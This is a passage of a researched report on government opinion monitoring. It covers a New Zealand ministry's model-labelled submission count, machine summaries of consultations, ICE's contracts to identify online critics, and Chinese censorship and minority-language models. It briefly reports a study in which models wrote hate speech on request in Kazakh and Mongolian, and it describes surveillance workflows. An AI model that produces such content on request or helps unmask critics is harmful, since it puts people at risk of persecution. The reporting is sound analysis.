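- **Unclear**, because a note under that label covers people who disagree with aspects of the bill but don't explicitly oppose all of it.

The prompt doesn't rank the rules, so the model had to choose which to follow. If it usually followed the list for "oppose", it would have counted some people who only wanted changes as opponents.

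The second prompt works differently, relying partly on the answer to question 33 of the online form. "No" means "oppose" and "yes" means "support", unless the text indicates otherwise. A person who writes only that current regulation is fine and nothing needs to change counts as an opponent. This is a reasonable guess, since the bill would change things, but that person may never have considered the bill. The prompt also has a "neutral" label, which doesn't appear in the published totals.

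Both prompts have a heading for submissions made through the online form, but 16,101 of the 22,821 submissions came by email. The heading may be a mistake, but the released documents don't show which instructions the model followed for most submissions.

None of this could plausibly have reversed the result. Opposition would have fallen below half only if the model had wrongly labelled about 8,700 submissions as opposed, or 43 percent of those it put in that group. Even if every unclear submission had been in favour, support would have been only 12 percent.

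The number of supporters is much less certain. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), a briefing for Seymour dated 21 February, gave early totals of 19,789 opposed, 100 in full or partial support and 2,667 unclear. By the final count, the number of supporters had fallen by almost a quarter, to 76, even though the total had grown by 265 submissions. Opposition stayed at 88 percent. On a more evenly divided bill, contradictory rules could have changed which side was ahead.

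The ministry could have measured how much the rules mattered by rerunning the model with the contradictions removed. This would probably cost less than $10 at current prices for cheap models.

### Whose reasons the ministry read

The model recorded only which side people were on, so staff read 939 submissions themselves to find out why. They chose every submission from an organisation, iwi or hapū, plus any other longer than 10,000 characters, apart from 605 that reused somebody else's text. The ministry grouped those 605 together and left them out of its charts.

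The 939 submissions came from only 4 percent of submitters but contained 34 percent of all the text. Staff analysed the reasons given by 357 of the 367 organisations but only 482 of the 22,340 individuals, or about one in 46. An individual who wrote two careful pages in opposition was counted as an opponent, but their argument was probably left out of the charts.

A citizen accused the Ministry for Regulation of disregarding shorter submissions. The ministry denied this in its *Official information request* (2025) of 17 June, saying it had chosen the submissions likely to contain the most detailed feedback. Staff had also read hundreds of other detailed submissions, including some from academics and legal experts. Reading detailed submissions is a good way to find legal flaws in a bill, but it can't show which objections were most common among the 20,108 opponents.

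Consult could have attached themes to all 22,821 submissions. The ministry instead used a model to measure opposition to the bill, the task that needed a model least. An official could have read 100 submissions chosen at random and estimated opposition with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With opposition at 88 percent, that would have been precise enough for any decision about the bill.

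### Bots and templates

In June 2025 Seymour, by then also deputy prime minister, dismissed the count, claiming that 99.5 percent of the submissions came from "bots", according to RNZ's *ACT leader David Seymour suggested 'bots' drove 'fake submissions'* (2025). RNZ (2025) noted two days later that he had given no evidence and activists had used online tools to help people submit.

In February, Seymour's own Ministry for Regulation had told him that an initial analysis of email addresses found no evidence of spam bots or other fake activity. Many submissions followed templates, but the ministry included them because they appeared to come from real people. When a citizen asked for any information that supported the 99.5 percent figure, the ministry replied on 2 July that none existed (*Official information request*, 2025).

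One of the example templates the ministry attached was a list of 100 sentences about the bill and the Treaty. If each person picked five, there would be about 75 million possible combinations, so software that looks for identical submissions would miss most of those written this way. The ministry's check of email addresses might not have caught a careful fraudster, and the ministry doesn't say in its published account that it contacted a sample of senders to ask whether they had written in.

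Seymour later said he had meant online campaigns. In a statement quoted by Aaron W in *All information supporting your claim regarding Regulatory Standards Bill Submissions*, he also complained that journalists were treating an unrepresentative sample as public opinion. He was right about this, and the ministry itself notes that it hadn't assessed whether submitters resembled the population. But his first remark had accused the submitters of being fake, which is a different claim.

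### What the count changed

The bill went ahead despite the count. The February briefing, written while staff were still analysing submissions, recorded Seymour's plan to seek Cabinet decisions by April 2025 and introduce the bill by May. Cabinet agreed the main policies on 5 May, and the bill had its first reading on 22 May, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Standards Bill Consideration of Departmental Report* (2025).

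Parliament then invited submissions of its own, and more than 98 percent of them opposed the bill. Parliament still passed it on 13 November, by 68 votes to 55. RNZ's *Controversial Regulatory Standards Bill passes third reading* (2025) explains that the National Party and New Zealand First had promised in their coalition agreements with ACT, Seymour's party, to pass the bill.

The submissions may have influenced the details of the bill. The ministry advised Seymour on the second round of submissions in July, and the bill changed after the committee stage. Palmer reports in *Regulatory Standards Bill passes final hurdle* that constitutional experts thought the changes did little to fix it. Nobody could have worked out which clause to amend from a total of 88 percent opposed, so any changes that submissions led to probably came from the ones that people read closely.

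The count did give opponents an official number, which Seymour then had to explain away. Opposition to the law also continued after the vote. The Labour Party (2025) cited the lack of support in the parliamentary submissions when it promised to repeal the law within 100 days of taking office. A week after voting for the bill, Winston Peters, the leader of New Zealand First, also promised to repeal it, according to The Spinoff's *Underdog tale*.

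The law took effect in July 2026, and the new board published its first findings in October. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon would need the centrist Opportunity Party's support to stay in power. The law's future may depend on who forms the next government.

### Do machine summaries lose minority views?

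When the Incubator tested whether corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out those that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, because a small change in the count can move a rare theme many places. Its reassuring result therefore covers only common views, and the published tests would probably not detect errors that change the ranking of rare ones.

Reviewers of Consult could also mark a response "none of the above" if it made a real point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.5 percent of responses in the second round, or about 3,200. It is impossible to tell from the percentage alone whether these were thousands of unrelated remarks or included a few hundred people making the same overlooked argument.

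In the transport department's blind test, people had identified 165 themes across 11 questions. The tool found 124 of them, about three quarters, without help. The department doesn't say whether the missed themes were the rare ones. About half of the themes the tool proposed had no match on the human list. Some may have been real points that people had overlooked, and others may have been made up.

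The department's tool also searches separately for "golden insights", the department's term for rare themes that could matter for policy. In live consultations, officials checked the tool's list of these themes while reading a random sample of responses. By this measure, the tool found 90 percent of the 749 rare themes on the final lists, including all those in the driving-test consultation.

The problem is that a small sample seldom contains a rare view. In one worked example, the department recommends reading 120 responses. This table shows how likely a reviewer would be to come across a view at least once in 120 replies, if 25,600 people had replied to the question:

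| Share of replies with the view | Number of people | Chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,280 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 256 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 11% |

If the tool overlooked a point that 26 people had made, the official would most likely overlook it too, and the tool would still get a perfect score on the test. Those 26 people might be the only ones who had noticed that a new booking rule would exclude drivers with a particular disability. To check for this, the department could add a few invented replies that raise a rare objection and see whether that objection reaches the final list.

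The older method has the same weakness. The department's guidance recommends that researchers read 100 to 200 responses to draw up their themes, which would give them at most an 18 percent chance of seeing that view. For very large consultations, officials sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses. Even if it misses many rare arguments, a model that reads every response could well find more of them than the older method does.

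A summary can also misrepresent people who express themselves differently from the majority. The transport department cites Ashwin and colleagues, who found that models' labelling errors depended on interviewees' characteristics, though without a consistent pattern. The department looked for such differences among about 1,200 people and found nothing systematic, but it had recruited them all online, and only 11 were aged 70 or over and only 7 had no formal qualifications. Consult scored almost the same for disabled people (0.819) as for others (0.815), although the reviewers had seen Consult's labels.

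In New Zealand, the model labelled 22 percent of submissions from iwi and hapū as unclear, compared with 11 percent of those from individuals. Some of these submissions may have taken a conditional position that didn't fit any of the labels. The model may also have missed opposition expressed in unfamiliar terms. The ministry didn't publish error rates for each group, so nobody outside it can tell which happened.

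Summaries can also exaggerate a minority's importance. The New Zealand summary opens with six common reasons for opposing the bill and six for supporting it, although opponents outnumbered supporters by more than 260 to one. Listing both sides' reasons helps a minister understand the arguments, but a reader who skipped the totals might think the public was evenly split.

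## How do elected governments monitor social media?

Governments also read what citizens write for each other on social media, often only to learn what worries people. In the best-documented recent case, a government agency also wanted to identify the people who were complaining.

### Tracking reactions and vaccine doubts

Government communications offices monitor social media for reactions to decisions. In April 2018 the British government set up a Rapid Response Unit to track which stories were spreading online. Britain joined air strikes on Syria the same month, and the unit noticed that people who searched for the strikes with terms such as "false flag" were finding unreliable sites. The government's own account of the strikes didn't appear in the first 15 pages of Google results. Within hours the unit had moved it to the top, according to Alex Aiken, then the government's head of communications.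 This was aggregate monitoring, since the unit needed to know which claims were popular but not who believed them. The government used the information to change what people read about the strikes and did not change its policy.

Health agencies also monitor social media for doubts about vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published regular reports on vaccine confidence. Its analysts combined social media posts with news coverage, surveys and the questions people sent to the agency. They grouped the concerns into themes and rated how much each might reduce vaccination. The reports described these concerns in aggregate.

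Using several sources was sensible because a survey can show whether a rumour popular on social media worries many people who never post. An agency can answer a rumour about side effects without knowing exactly how many people believe it, so errors in the count matter less to the agency than to a minister deciding whether to drop a bill.

### What ICE requested

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, was looking for a contractor to monitor the internet for threats to its staff, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You're Posting Negative Things About It Online* (February 2025). ICE wanted the contractor to classify social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative, and to provide regular totals of "negative references to ICE".

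If ICE had requested nothing else, this would have been crude aggregate monitoring, because a post can have a negative tone without criticizing ICE.

But most of the request concerned individuals. In its undated statement of objectives, ICE asked for a screenshot of each threatening post and its author's real identity. If ICE asked for more, the contractor would have 24 hours to supply whatever it could find of the author's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history. If the contractor couldn't fully identify the author, ICE would accept a photograph, a partial name, and a possible school and relatives. ICE also asked for psychological profiles, facial recognition and the content of deleted messages.

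The request limited contractors to publicly available sources and barred them from interacting with the people who had posted. But ICE defined the posts it wanted loosely. Signs that somebody might carry out a threat included "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". Contractors also had to look for anything that suggested a disruption to ICE operations, which could include a neighbour's post that ICE vans are parked outside a school.

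Much of this predates the second Trump administration. The Intercept found that ICE had published a nearly identical document in 2020, which led to a $5.5 million contract with Barbaricum. The later version still listed Vine, a video app that closed in 2017, so officials had probably been reusing the text for years.

ICE had also used a search tool from another company, Giant Oak. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said in its *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023) that the targets of those investigations were not American, but that the tool could also bring up information about associates who were.

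### What ICE bought

ICE revised its request in May 2025. According to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026), the new version names nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Bluesky and Reddit. Contractors were to summarise criticism of ICE every day and track a user's emotions, topics and frequency of posting over days, weeks or months. This tracking uses sentiment analysis to monitor individuals rather than to measure the public's mood.

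A notice in SAM Daily (2025) invited small businesses to show by 11 June that they could do the work. Sixteen companies bid, and on 22 September ICE hired Amivero, a Virginia firm, for up to $8.19 million over three years. By December 2026 ICE had committed $3.4 million of that. Amivero passed work on to Guidehouse, a much larger consultancy, according to Talking Points Memo's *REVEALED* (2026), a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation.

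ICE made another purchase public the same month. Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025) reports that the agency agreed to pay $5.7 million over five years for licences to Zignal Labs, an AI-driven platform for monitoring social media.

A third project involved monitoring individuals from the start and had little to do with public opinion. In October 2025, ICE's draft *Performance Work Statement* set out plans for contractors to help locate immigrants the agency wanted to arrest, partly through social media. The Verge's *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon* cites a document with plans for about 12 contractors in Vermont and 16 in California, some of them available at all times.

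These contracts prove that ICE paid for monitoring, but not that it received everything it requested. For example, ICE doesn't seem to have published any totals of negative references, so outsiders can't tell whether Amivero produces them.

### What ICE did with the information

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that ICE contractors were searching social media around the clock and preparing daily reports and files on people they flagged. According to the article's opening, which appears in The Currency's *How ICE is weaponizing social media against its critics*, the program had caught up American citizens and groups that warn their neighbours about ICE activity. The files list names, workplaces and Social Security numbers, much as ICE had requested.

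ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which usually investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees, coordinated much of this work. From January 2025 to March 2026, it investigated at least 131 incidents of threats or doxxing (publishing someone's personal details without their consent).

Many critics post under false names, so DHS sent social media companies hundreds of subpoenas (legal demands for information) to identify those critics. Lawyers told the Journal that the number of subpoenas began to rise sharply in September 2025, when Amivero's contract took effect. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove that Amivero's reports led to any particular subpoena.

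On 1 December 2026, The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published their own investigation, which revealed the list of nine platforms and drew attention to privacy rules that ICE had approved in August 2025. Under those rules, the Office of Professional Responsibility may run searches on members of the public it is targeting. ICE doesn't directly notify people when it captures their posts. According to YAC News, the only ways it offers them to avoid collection are to stop posting or to restrict who can see their posts.

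### How a count of criticism becomes a list of critics

Suppose a woman posts under a nickname, "ICE took my neighbour this morning. They're back on Elm Street, so go and film them." With the services that ICE requested and the powers that DHS has used, the post could lead to a visit from federal agents:

1. A program collects the post because it mentions ICE. It saves the nickname, the time and a link along with the words.
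2. The program labels the tone negative and adds one to the day's total. It could delete the nickname now without changing the total.
3. An analyst decides that people filming on Elm Street might disrupt an operation, and puts a screenshot and the link in the daily report.
4. The contractor reads the woman's older posts, then looks for accounts on other platforms that share her nickname or her photograph.
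5. ICE asks for a fuller report. The contractor searches public records for her name, address, employer and Social Security number.
6. If she is still anonymous, DHS or a prosecutor sends the platform a subpoena for her account details.
7. Agents go to her home.

ICE requested the first five steps in writing. Reporters and court records have documented files, subpoenas and visits, but nobody seems to have publicly traced all seven steps for one person.

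ICE had a reason to keep names after step 2, because it also wanted to find people who might attack its staff. This aim is legitimate, but collecting every critical post exposes far more people to investigation than searching only for threats would.

Errors also do more harm when a program is used to identify authors rather than count posts. If a million posts mentioned ICE in a month and 100 of them contained real threats, a program that caught 90 percent of the threats and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other posts would flag 90 threats and about 10,000 harmless posts. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged posts would be a threat. A hand-labelled sample could be used to correct the total, but it wouldn't show which authors were harmless, so somebody would have to read every flagged post before acting on it.

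### Does ICE use a language model for this?

No public document appears to show that ICE uses a language model to monitor social media. The statement of objectives calls for sentiment analysis, automatic alerts and "social and behavioral sciences", but it doesn't specify a type of software, and older programs can sort posts by tone without a language model. Zignal's product is AI-driven, but that doesn't necessarily mean it uses a language model. According to YAC News, ICE's privacy assessment of August 2025 describes searches built on threat-related keywords, which don't require one either.

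The money seems to pay mostly for people. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff on Amivero's order. If ICE spends the full $8.19 million over three years, that comes to about $182,000 a year per person. A cheap language model would cost $40 per million posts, so $8.19 million would pay for labelling about 200 billion posts.

A language model would therefore save ICE little work on counting. It would save more on the tasks those 15 people presumably do now, such as reading someone's old posts and deciding whether two accounts belong to the same person. Commercial models can already do much of this, so the number of analysts may soon stop limiting how many files ICE can compile.

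### The threats that ICE cites

ICE justifies the monitoring by citing attacks on its staff. DHS says that since Donald Trump returned to office, assaults on officers have risen by 1,300 percent, vehicle attacks by 3,200 percent and death threats by 8,000 percent. A spokesperson denied that the agency was trying to "squash" free speech and said it investigates only credible threats, according to Raw Story's *ICE builds round-the-clock hunt to unmask online accounts* (2026).

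Some of the threats are real, and prosecutors have won convictions. But the 8,000 percent increase in death threats means little without the annual count, which DHS withheld when reporters asked for it. The increase means 81 times as many threats, which could be a rise from 1 to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media* objects that DHS had supported the figure in a press release with only four examples, one of them an ambiguous TikTok video.

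Even a large rise in threats wouldn't explain why ICE wants a daily count of criticism. The count might be defensible if surges of hostility online warned of attacks, but ICE doesn't seem to have published any evidence that they do.

Critics of the program argue that officials are treating rude posts as threats. Lauren Regan, a civil rights lawyer who has represented several people investigated for their posts, told the Journal that she had seen "nothing that comes close to true threats". Jeramie Scott, a privacy lawyer, says in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people whose views it dislikes. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer at DHS, said that the program discourages protected speech.

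ICE's leaders have sometimes failed to distinguish protest from violence. Todd Lyons, then the agency's acting director, said in an interview that the presence of shields, rocks and tear gas grenades among protesters in Chicago proved that anti-ICE activity was a matter of domestic terrorism and not free speech, the Daily Herald reported. Throwing rocks is a crime, but most people who criticise ICE online have not done so.

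### What the courts have decided

The clearest ruling so far concerns an email that David Streever of Rochester, New York, sent to Lyons in January 2026, after federal immigration officers had shot and killed people in Minneapolis. Streever called Lyons a "monstrous human being" and compared him to a Nazi. Five months later, agents left a notice at Streever's home warning that he might have broken federal law.

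Streever was travelling at the time. According to his lawyers' account, reproduced in the Free Speech Center's *Federal court says ICE threatened critic by serving him with 'Warning Notice'* (2026), an agent then turned up at his hotel in New York City, although his wife hadn't told agents where he was staying. ICE hadn't needed monitoring software to identify Streever, because he had written to its director, but the case shows what officials were willing to do once they had a critic's name.

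Streever sued, and on 15 September Judge Rudolph Contreras ordered DHS and ICE not to threaten him again over protected speech while the case continues. NPR's *Judge blocks DHS from acting against a man over a harsh email* (2026) reports that the government defended the investigation by citing a rise in threats against officials, but never argued that this email was a threat it could prosecute. The government also said it had closed the investigation before Streever sued. The order protects only Streever and does not restrict the monitoring program.

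Courts have been less consistent about letting the government identify anonymous users. DHS can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, but it has often withdrawn them when someone objected. Reddit refused to identify 11 accounts that had criticised federal actions, and DHS withdrew its requests. Federal prosecutors have since turned to grand jury subpoenas, which are part of secret criminal investigations and are harder to fight. The Journal found ten people who had resisted either kind of subpoena. Judges upheld four grand jury subpoenas, the government dropped three cases, and three were still pending in August. None of the ten people had been charged.

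In November, four anonymous users of Bluesky, Instagram and X began a broader challenge by filing a class action against senior officials over a grand jury inquiry known as "Investigation 18". Prosecutors had sent platforms at least 35 subpoenas to identify pseudonymous critics of ICE, according to *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that officials are using the inquiry to try to gather intelligence on critics and retaliate against them, violating their rights to free speech and privacy. They are asking the court to stop it for everyone affected. In *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026), the ACLU, which represents the plaintiffs, calls the case the first systemic civil challenge to these subpoenas. The court has not yet ruled on these claims.

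A win for the plaintiffs would make it harder to unmask people who post anonymously, but it might do little to protect people who post under their own names, because contractors can build files on them without a subpoena.

### Britain and India

British officials also recorded comments by individual critics, though on a smaller scale and with milder consequences. During the pandemic, a government unit that monitored disinformation about COVID-19 hired Logically, a company that uses AI to search social media. In 2023 the campaign group Big Brother Watch published records showing that this unit and others, including the Rapid Response Unit, had logged comments by journalists, academics and members of parliament who criticised pandemic policy. The Telegraph reported that one of Logically's reports included a post by a statistician who studies confidence in vaccines.

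The British government replied that the units tracked trends and didn't target individuals. That can be true even though the reports held information about individuals, because a report on a popular argument usually quotes somebody making it, which puts that person in a government file. Officials could have avoided recording much of this information by paraphrasing the posts and leaving out the names.

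British police have since begun similar work, with a unit that scans online discussion of immigration and unrest (Bennett, *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy*). The unit would need only the total number of posts from each place to predict where a riot might start. But police can also arrest people for some kinds of post, so unlike a health agency, they have a reason to keep names.

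India's government planned a system to monitor both public opinion and individual users. In 2018 a state-owned company invited bids to build a "Social Media Communication Hub" for the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. The software was to sort posts by sentiment, report on the mood in each district, and give officials a "360 degree view" of the people creating buzz around a topic. The ministry also wanted help working out how to instil nationalistic feelings in the public.

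Mahua Moitra, an opposition politician, challenged the plan in the Supreme Court, where a judge said it would be like creating a surveillance state. The government withdrew the plan in August 2018, before anyone had built the system.

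## How do authoritarian governments use opinion monitoring?

By the time India abandoned its monitoring plan in 2018, Chinese government offices had been buying similar systems for about a decade. ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed roughly 3,100 procurement notices from January 2007 to August 2020. The offices wanted software and staff to track, steer and sometimes delete what people wrote online.

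Chinese officials call what they monitor *yuqing*, usually translated as "public opinion". The literary scholar Perry Link explains it as what the masses say about matters that concern their rulers. The offices that monitor it mostly look for complaints that might spread, rather than estimating what share of adults support a policy.

Most of the evidence about this industry is paperwork. A patent, proposal or request for bids proves only that somebody had a plan. A contract proves that somebody bought a system, but to confirm that it was used, researchers need something like a finished report, a work log or an admission. Many of ChinaFile's most detailed examples are requests for bids, which show what officials wanted but don't always show what they received.

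### Who buys monitoring in China, and who sells it

Propaganda departments appear most often in the notices of awarded contracts, followed by the police. Courts, hospitals, tax offices, universities and the Export-Import Bank of China also bought monitoring systems. In 2016 the State Council, China's cabinet, told government agencies at every level to monitor and respond to public opinion, and many made their own arrangements. In Beijing alone, about 40 party and state offices sought separate systems. Most wanted to know what people were saying about them. The traffic police in Lanzhou, for example, asked for round-the-clock monitoring of posts that mentioned their office.

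Some of the sellers are private companies, such as Eefung Software. Others have ties to the state. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security part-owns Run Technologies, and CYYUN is linked to the Communist Youth League. Subsidiaries of the state media outlets People's Daily, Xinhua News Agency and Global Times compete for the same contracts. Xinhua's subsidiary also offers local officials a channel for reporting major incidents directly to the central authorities.

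State media sell reports on foreign coverage too. China Media Project, a research group, describes a contract under which a Global Times subsidiary will write at least 274 reports for Beijing's propaganda office on how more than 100 foreign outlets cover the city. The purchase is confirmed, but the reports cover journalists abroad rather than Chinese citizens.

In 2013 The Beijing News estimated that two million government employees were monitoring social media. They sent local leaders daily text messages and written reports, according to South China Morning Post's *Two million employed monitor Chinese public opinion*.

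### What officials receive

In February 2020 Li Wenliang, a doctor whom police had punished for "spreading rumors" about the new coronavirus, died of COVID-19 in Wuhan. A company called Warming High-Tech had been tracking mentions of Li's name for several days. Within hours of the announcement of his death, it was drafting a special report for "relevant central authorities".

The report described a flood of "grief and indignation" online and advised officials to send more help to the worst-hit regions, answer people's demands quickly and acknowledge Li's contribution. It also advised them to find and shut down rumours and posts that foreign forces had spread with bad intent. ChinaFile describes a finished report, so this use is confirmed, although nobody outside the government knows who read it.

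Chinese authorities also ask for routine reports on public opinion. Beijing's traffic police expected 10 to 15 bulletins a day on sensitive posts and wanted the system to assign each day a "public opinion level". Fuzhou's propaganda department asked for reports on reactions to local policies, accidents, protests, speech attacking the party committee, and anything else that might hurt the city's reputation. Gansu province wanted information on how the public saw individual leaders, to help maintain their "good images".

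Some offices also wanted to monitor other offices. The propaganda department of Liucheng, a county in southern China, asked for a system that would rank the county's departments by their popularity with the public. A department head with a poor ranking would have to explain it to superiors, not to the citizens who had complained. Citizens might never learn the ranking, since some contractors must keep negative opinion "strictly confidential". In New Zealand, by contrast, opponents of the Regulatory Standards Bill could use the government's own count against it.

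Authoritarian governments often monitor individuals as well as aggregate opinion. Tianjin's disease control agency, for example, wanted to watch "5,000 sensitive Weibo accounts", while its American counterpart described doubts about vaccines without naming anyone.

### What happens after a report

Government offices can use opinion monitoring to get posts deleted. Private platforms carry out most of the censorship inside China, as Batke and Edelson explain in *Service-Level Censorship*, and few government offices can delete posts themselves. In 2017 the national tax administration told bidders for a monitoring contract that they would have to collect the links and sources behind any major negative story, so that it could ask the central internet regulator to help remove the posts.

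**Counter-messaging.** Officials also try to drown out complaints. Manuals for paid commentators tell them to "hog the seats on the Internet sofa" by flooding discussions with favourable posts, according to Good Authority's *Can the Chinese government really control the internet*. In 2019 the Beijing High People's Court asked for 10,000 Weibo accounts and 20,000 accounts on other sites, all of which had to appear to belong to people in 40 cities. The Lanzhou traffic police planned to use Eefung software to bury criticism by automatically replying to posts and upvoting others. These are plans, but if offices carried them out, they would also have filled each other's monitoring systems with fake opinion.

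Officials sometimes give people part of what they want. Mei and Wu (2024) studied how Chinese cities bought vaccines between 2014 and 2019, when people repeatedly got angry online about vaccine safety. They used the partly random early spread of social media to separate the effect of this anger from other differences between cities. Cities with stronger outbursts bought more of their vaccines through transparent procedures and moved from small local suppliers to reputable outside ones.

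This effect came from posts that attacked the government, not from posts that revealed new facts about vaccines. It was also larger where local officials were under more pressure from above. This suggests officials were responding more to the threat that public anger posed to them than to what they learned about vaccines. The study is good evidence that online opinion can change policy in China, but it doesn't show that officials learned about the anger from a monitoring contractor.

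The police withdrew their reprimand of Li in March 2020 and apologised to his family. This fits Warming High-Tech's advice to acknowledge Li's contribution, but the outcry was so large that officials could have noticed it without a contractor.

**Police action.** The 2016 directive reserved "investigating and punishing" online speech for police and internet regulators. Police also buy monitoring themselves. Leaked work logs from TopSec, a Chinese security company, list police projects in Dandong and two districts of Shanghai, including a "Cloud Monitoring Service Project", according to Security Affairs' *China firm TopSec provides censorship services*. The logs show that TopSec worked for the police, but the researchers who analysed them thought it only "likely" that the company was helping with censorship.

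Chinese police can identify the author of a post more easily than ICE can. Chinese law requires platforms to verify their users' identities, so police can trace an account to a real person even if it uses a made-up nickname, and anonymous users don't get the chance to fight a subpoena in court.

### What language models have changed since 2023

Language models can find sensitive content without a list of sensitive words, and a leaked database shows that somebody has used a model this way. The database contains 133,000 pieces of content, with instructions for a model on how to sort and rank them. The examples include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help from people whose local police were extorting entrepreneurs, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*.

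Global Voices reports that the system has 38 categories, including harmless ones such as sport, and seems to be mainly for classifying content related to public opinion. The database's exact origin is unknown. It shows that somebody prepared a language model for this work, but not that a government office used it.

Commercial products are easier to trace. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, drew on company filings, procurement documents and job advertisements. They describe three monitoring products from Eefung:

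- One follows news sites and produces analysis.
- One watches social networks around the clock and sends early warnings.
- One helps analysts write public-opinion reports, supposedly more than ten times as efficiently.

The last figure is Eefung's own sales claim. The product descriptions show that a government can buy the whole process from one company, from collecting posts to drafting the report. They use the term "big data", which doesn't prove that Eefung's tools use language models.

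Police use of language models seems modest so far. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that police were testing models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for tasks such as combining case data and analysing video. Most of these projects were still pilots, and police mostly used DeepSeek to draft documents. Local forces still depended heavily on human labour.

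Patents describe more ambitious systems. *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (China Media Project, 2026) discusses one from a law university in Chongqing for monitoring petitioners, who travel from office to office seeking redress for an injustice. The system would use cameras and microphones to look for signs of strong emotion when petitioners met officials. It would also treat certain facts as signs of high risk, including homelessness, staying indoors for a week, and posting inflammatory comments more than three times in a month. Nobody has shown that any office has adopted the system.

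China's leaders have an organisational reason to want such systems. According to Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Xi Jinping has centralised authority over internal security without unifying the many agencies that carry it out. They describe AI platforms as a workaround that should give the central leadership a better view of what is happening without a reorganisation.

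### What people still do

Ryan and colleagues examined about 100 job advertisements from 2025 for content reviewers, who decide which posts a platform should remove. Employers wanted "political acumen" and the ability to spot topics that were about to become popular. Baidu, which sells moderation software, leaves satire and coded speech to human reviewers. These reviewers are also expected to report the software's mistakes, which helps train the systems that could replace them.

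Wages help to explain this division of labour. The advertisements most often offered 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. At the $40 per million posts that a cheap American model costs, $420 would pay for about 10 million labels. A reviewer who took 28 seconds per post would read about 21,000 in a 160-hour month. It therefore makes sense to have a model read every post and pay people to judge the few thousand that are hard for it to classify.

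*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a system in which software scans content first and people decide ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, considers it unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on keeping order. A Taiwanese research institute put that spending at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget.

### Models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean

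Chinese companies have little commercial reason to build good models for minority languages. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans in a population of 1.4 billion, and not all of them use their group's language. The state has therefore paid for the work itself, and Ryan and colleagues show that it wants to use the resulting models to monitor opinion.

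Their main evidence is the website of a laboratory that the Ministry of Education set up at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. The laboratory develops models in all four languages. Its researchers describe collecting and sorting text, pictures and videos from minority regions and analysing their sentiment. According to the website, they will ultimately build a platform for "public-opinion prevention and control" that gives early warnings and supports decisions. A second centre at the university has received state funding for projects that include tracking topics across Tibetan and Chinese posts.

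Ryan and colleagues also cite a project that Lhasa's party committee and city government announced in June 2025 to promote Tibetan-language models, partly for "long-term stability". In September, the Tibetan branch of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, asked for bids to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers.

| Evidence | What it proves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory website | Researchers intend to build a monitoring platform | Plan |
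| Grants to the second centre | The state paid for research on monitoring | Purchase of research |
| Lhasa's announcement | The city wants Tibetan models | Plan |
| China Mobile's request for bids | The company had a Tibetan model to move | Plan to buy; no stated link to monitoring |

The report's summary makes a stronger claim, that China "is using" minority-language models to deepen surveillance and has begun testing sentiment analysis in some cases. These four documents don't show that anyone has run a finished platform on citizens' posts. One job advertisement sought a reviewer who knew Tibetan and Uyghur, which suggests that at least one employer still needed a human reviewer.

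A Tibetan-language model can also have ordinary uses. Tibetan Review reports that the developers of one, SunshineGLM, suggest using it in farming, tourism, education and health care. But a model that understands Tibetan well enough to translate it could probably also label posts by stance if given different instructions.

Demand for monitoring is likely to grow. A new Ethnic Unity Law, in force since the summer of 2026, tells local governments to strengthen "early warning" of risks in ethnic affairs. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that AI cannot yet fully enforce the law. In the paper's tests, models wrote hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian. This shows that their safeguards are weak in those languages, but it is only indirect evidence of how well the models would detect forbidden posts.

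A weak model wouldn't necessarily protect anyone. If it often mistook harmless Uyghur posts for separatism, police could investigate more innocent people in a region where the authorities have already arbitrarily detained many Uyghurs.

The Minzu laboratory also plans to collect text from countries along the Belt and Road, China's international infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and Tibetan speakers live in India and Nepal. A model built for Xinjiang or Tibet could also analyse what these speakers write.

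### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but some people there reach it through software that hides their location. The company has publicly described several cases in which it banned users after they asked ChatGPT for help with monitoring.

| Report | What the users asked for | What OpenAI couldn't confirm | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Sales pitches and code fixes for a tool that would search foreign platforms for posts about Chinese politics | Whether anybody had deployed the tool | Plan, with claims of use |
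| October 2025 | Project plans for a social media "probe" that would look for political, ethnic and religious content | Whether a government had used it | Plan |
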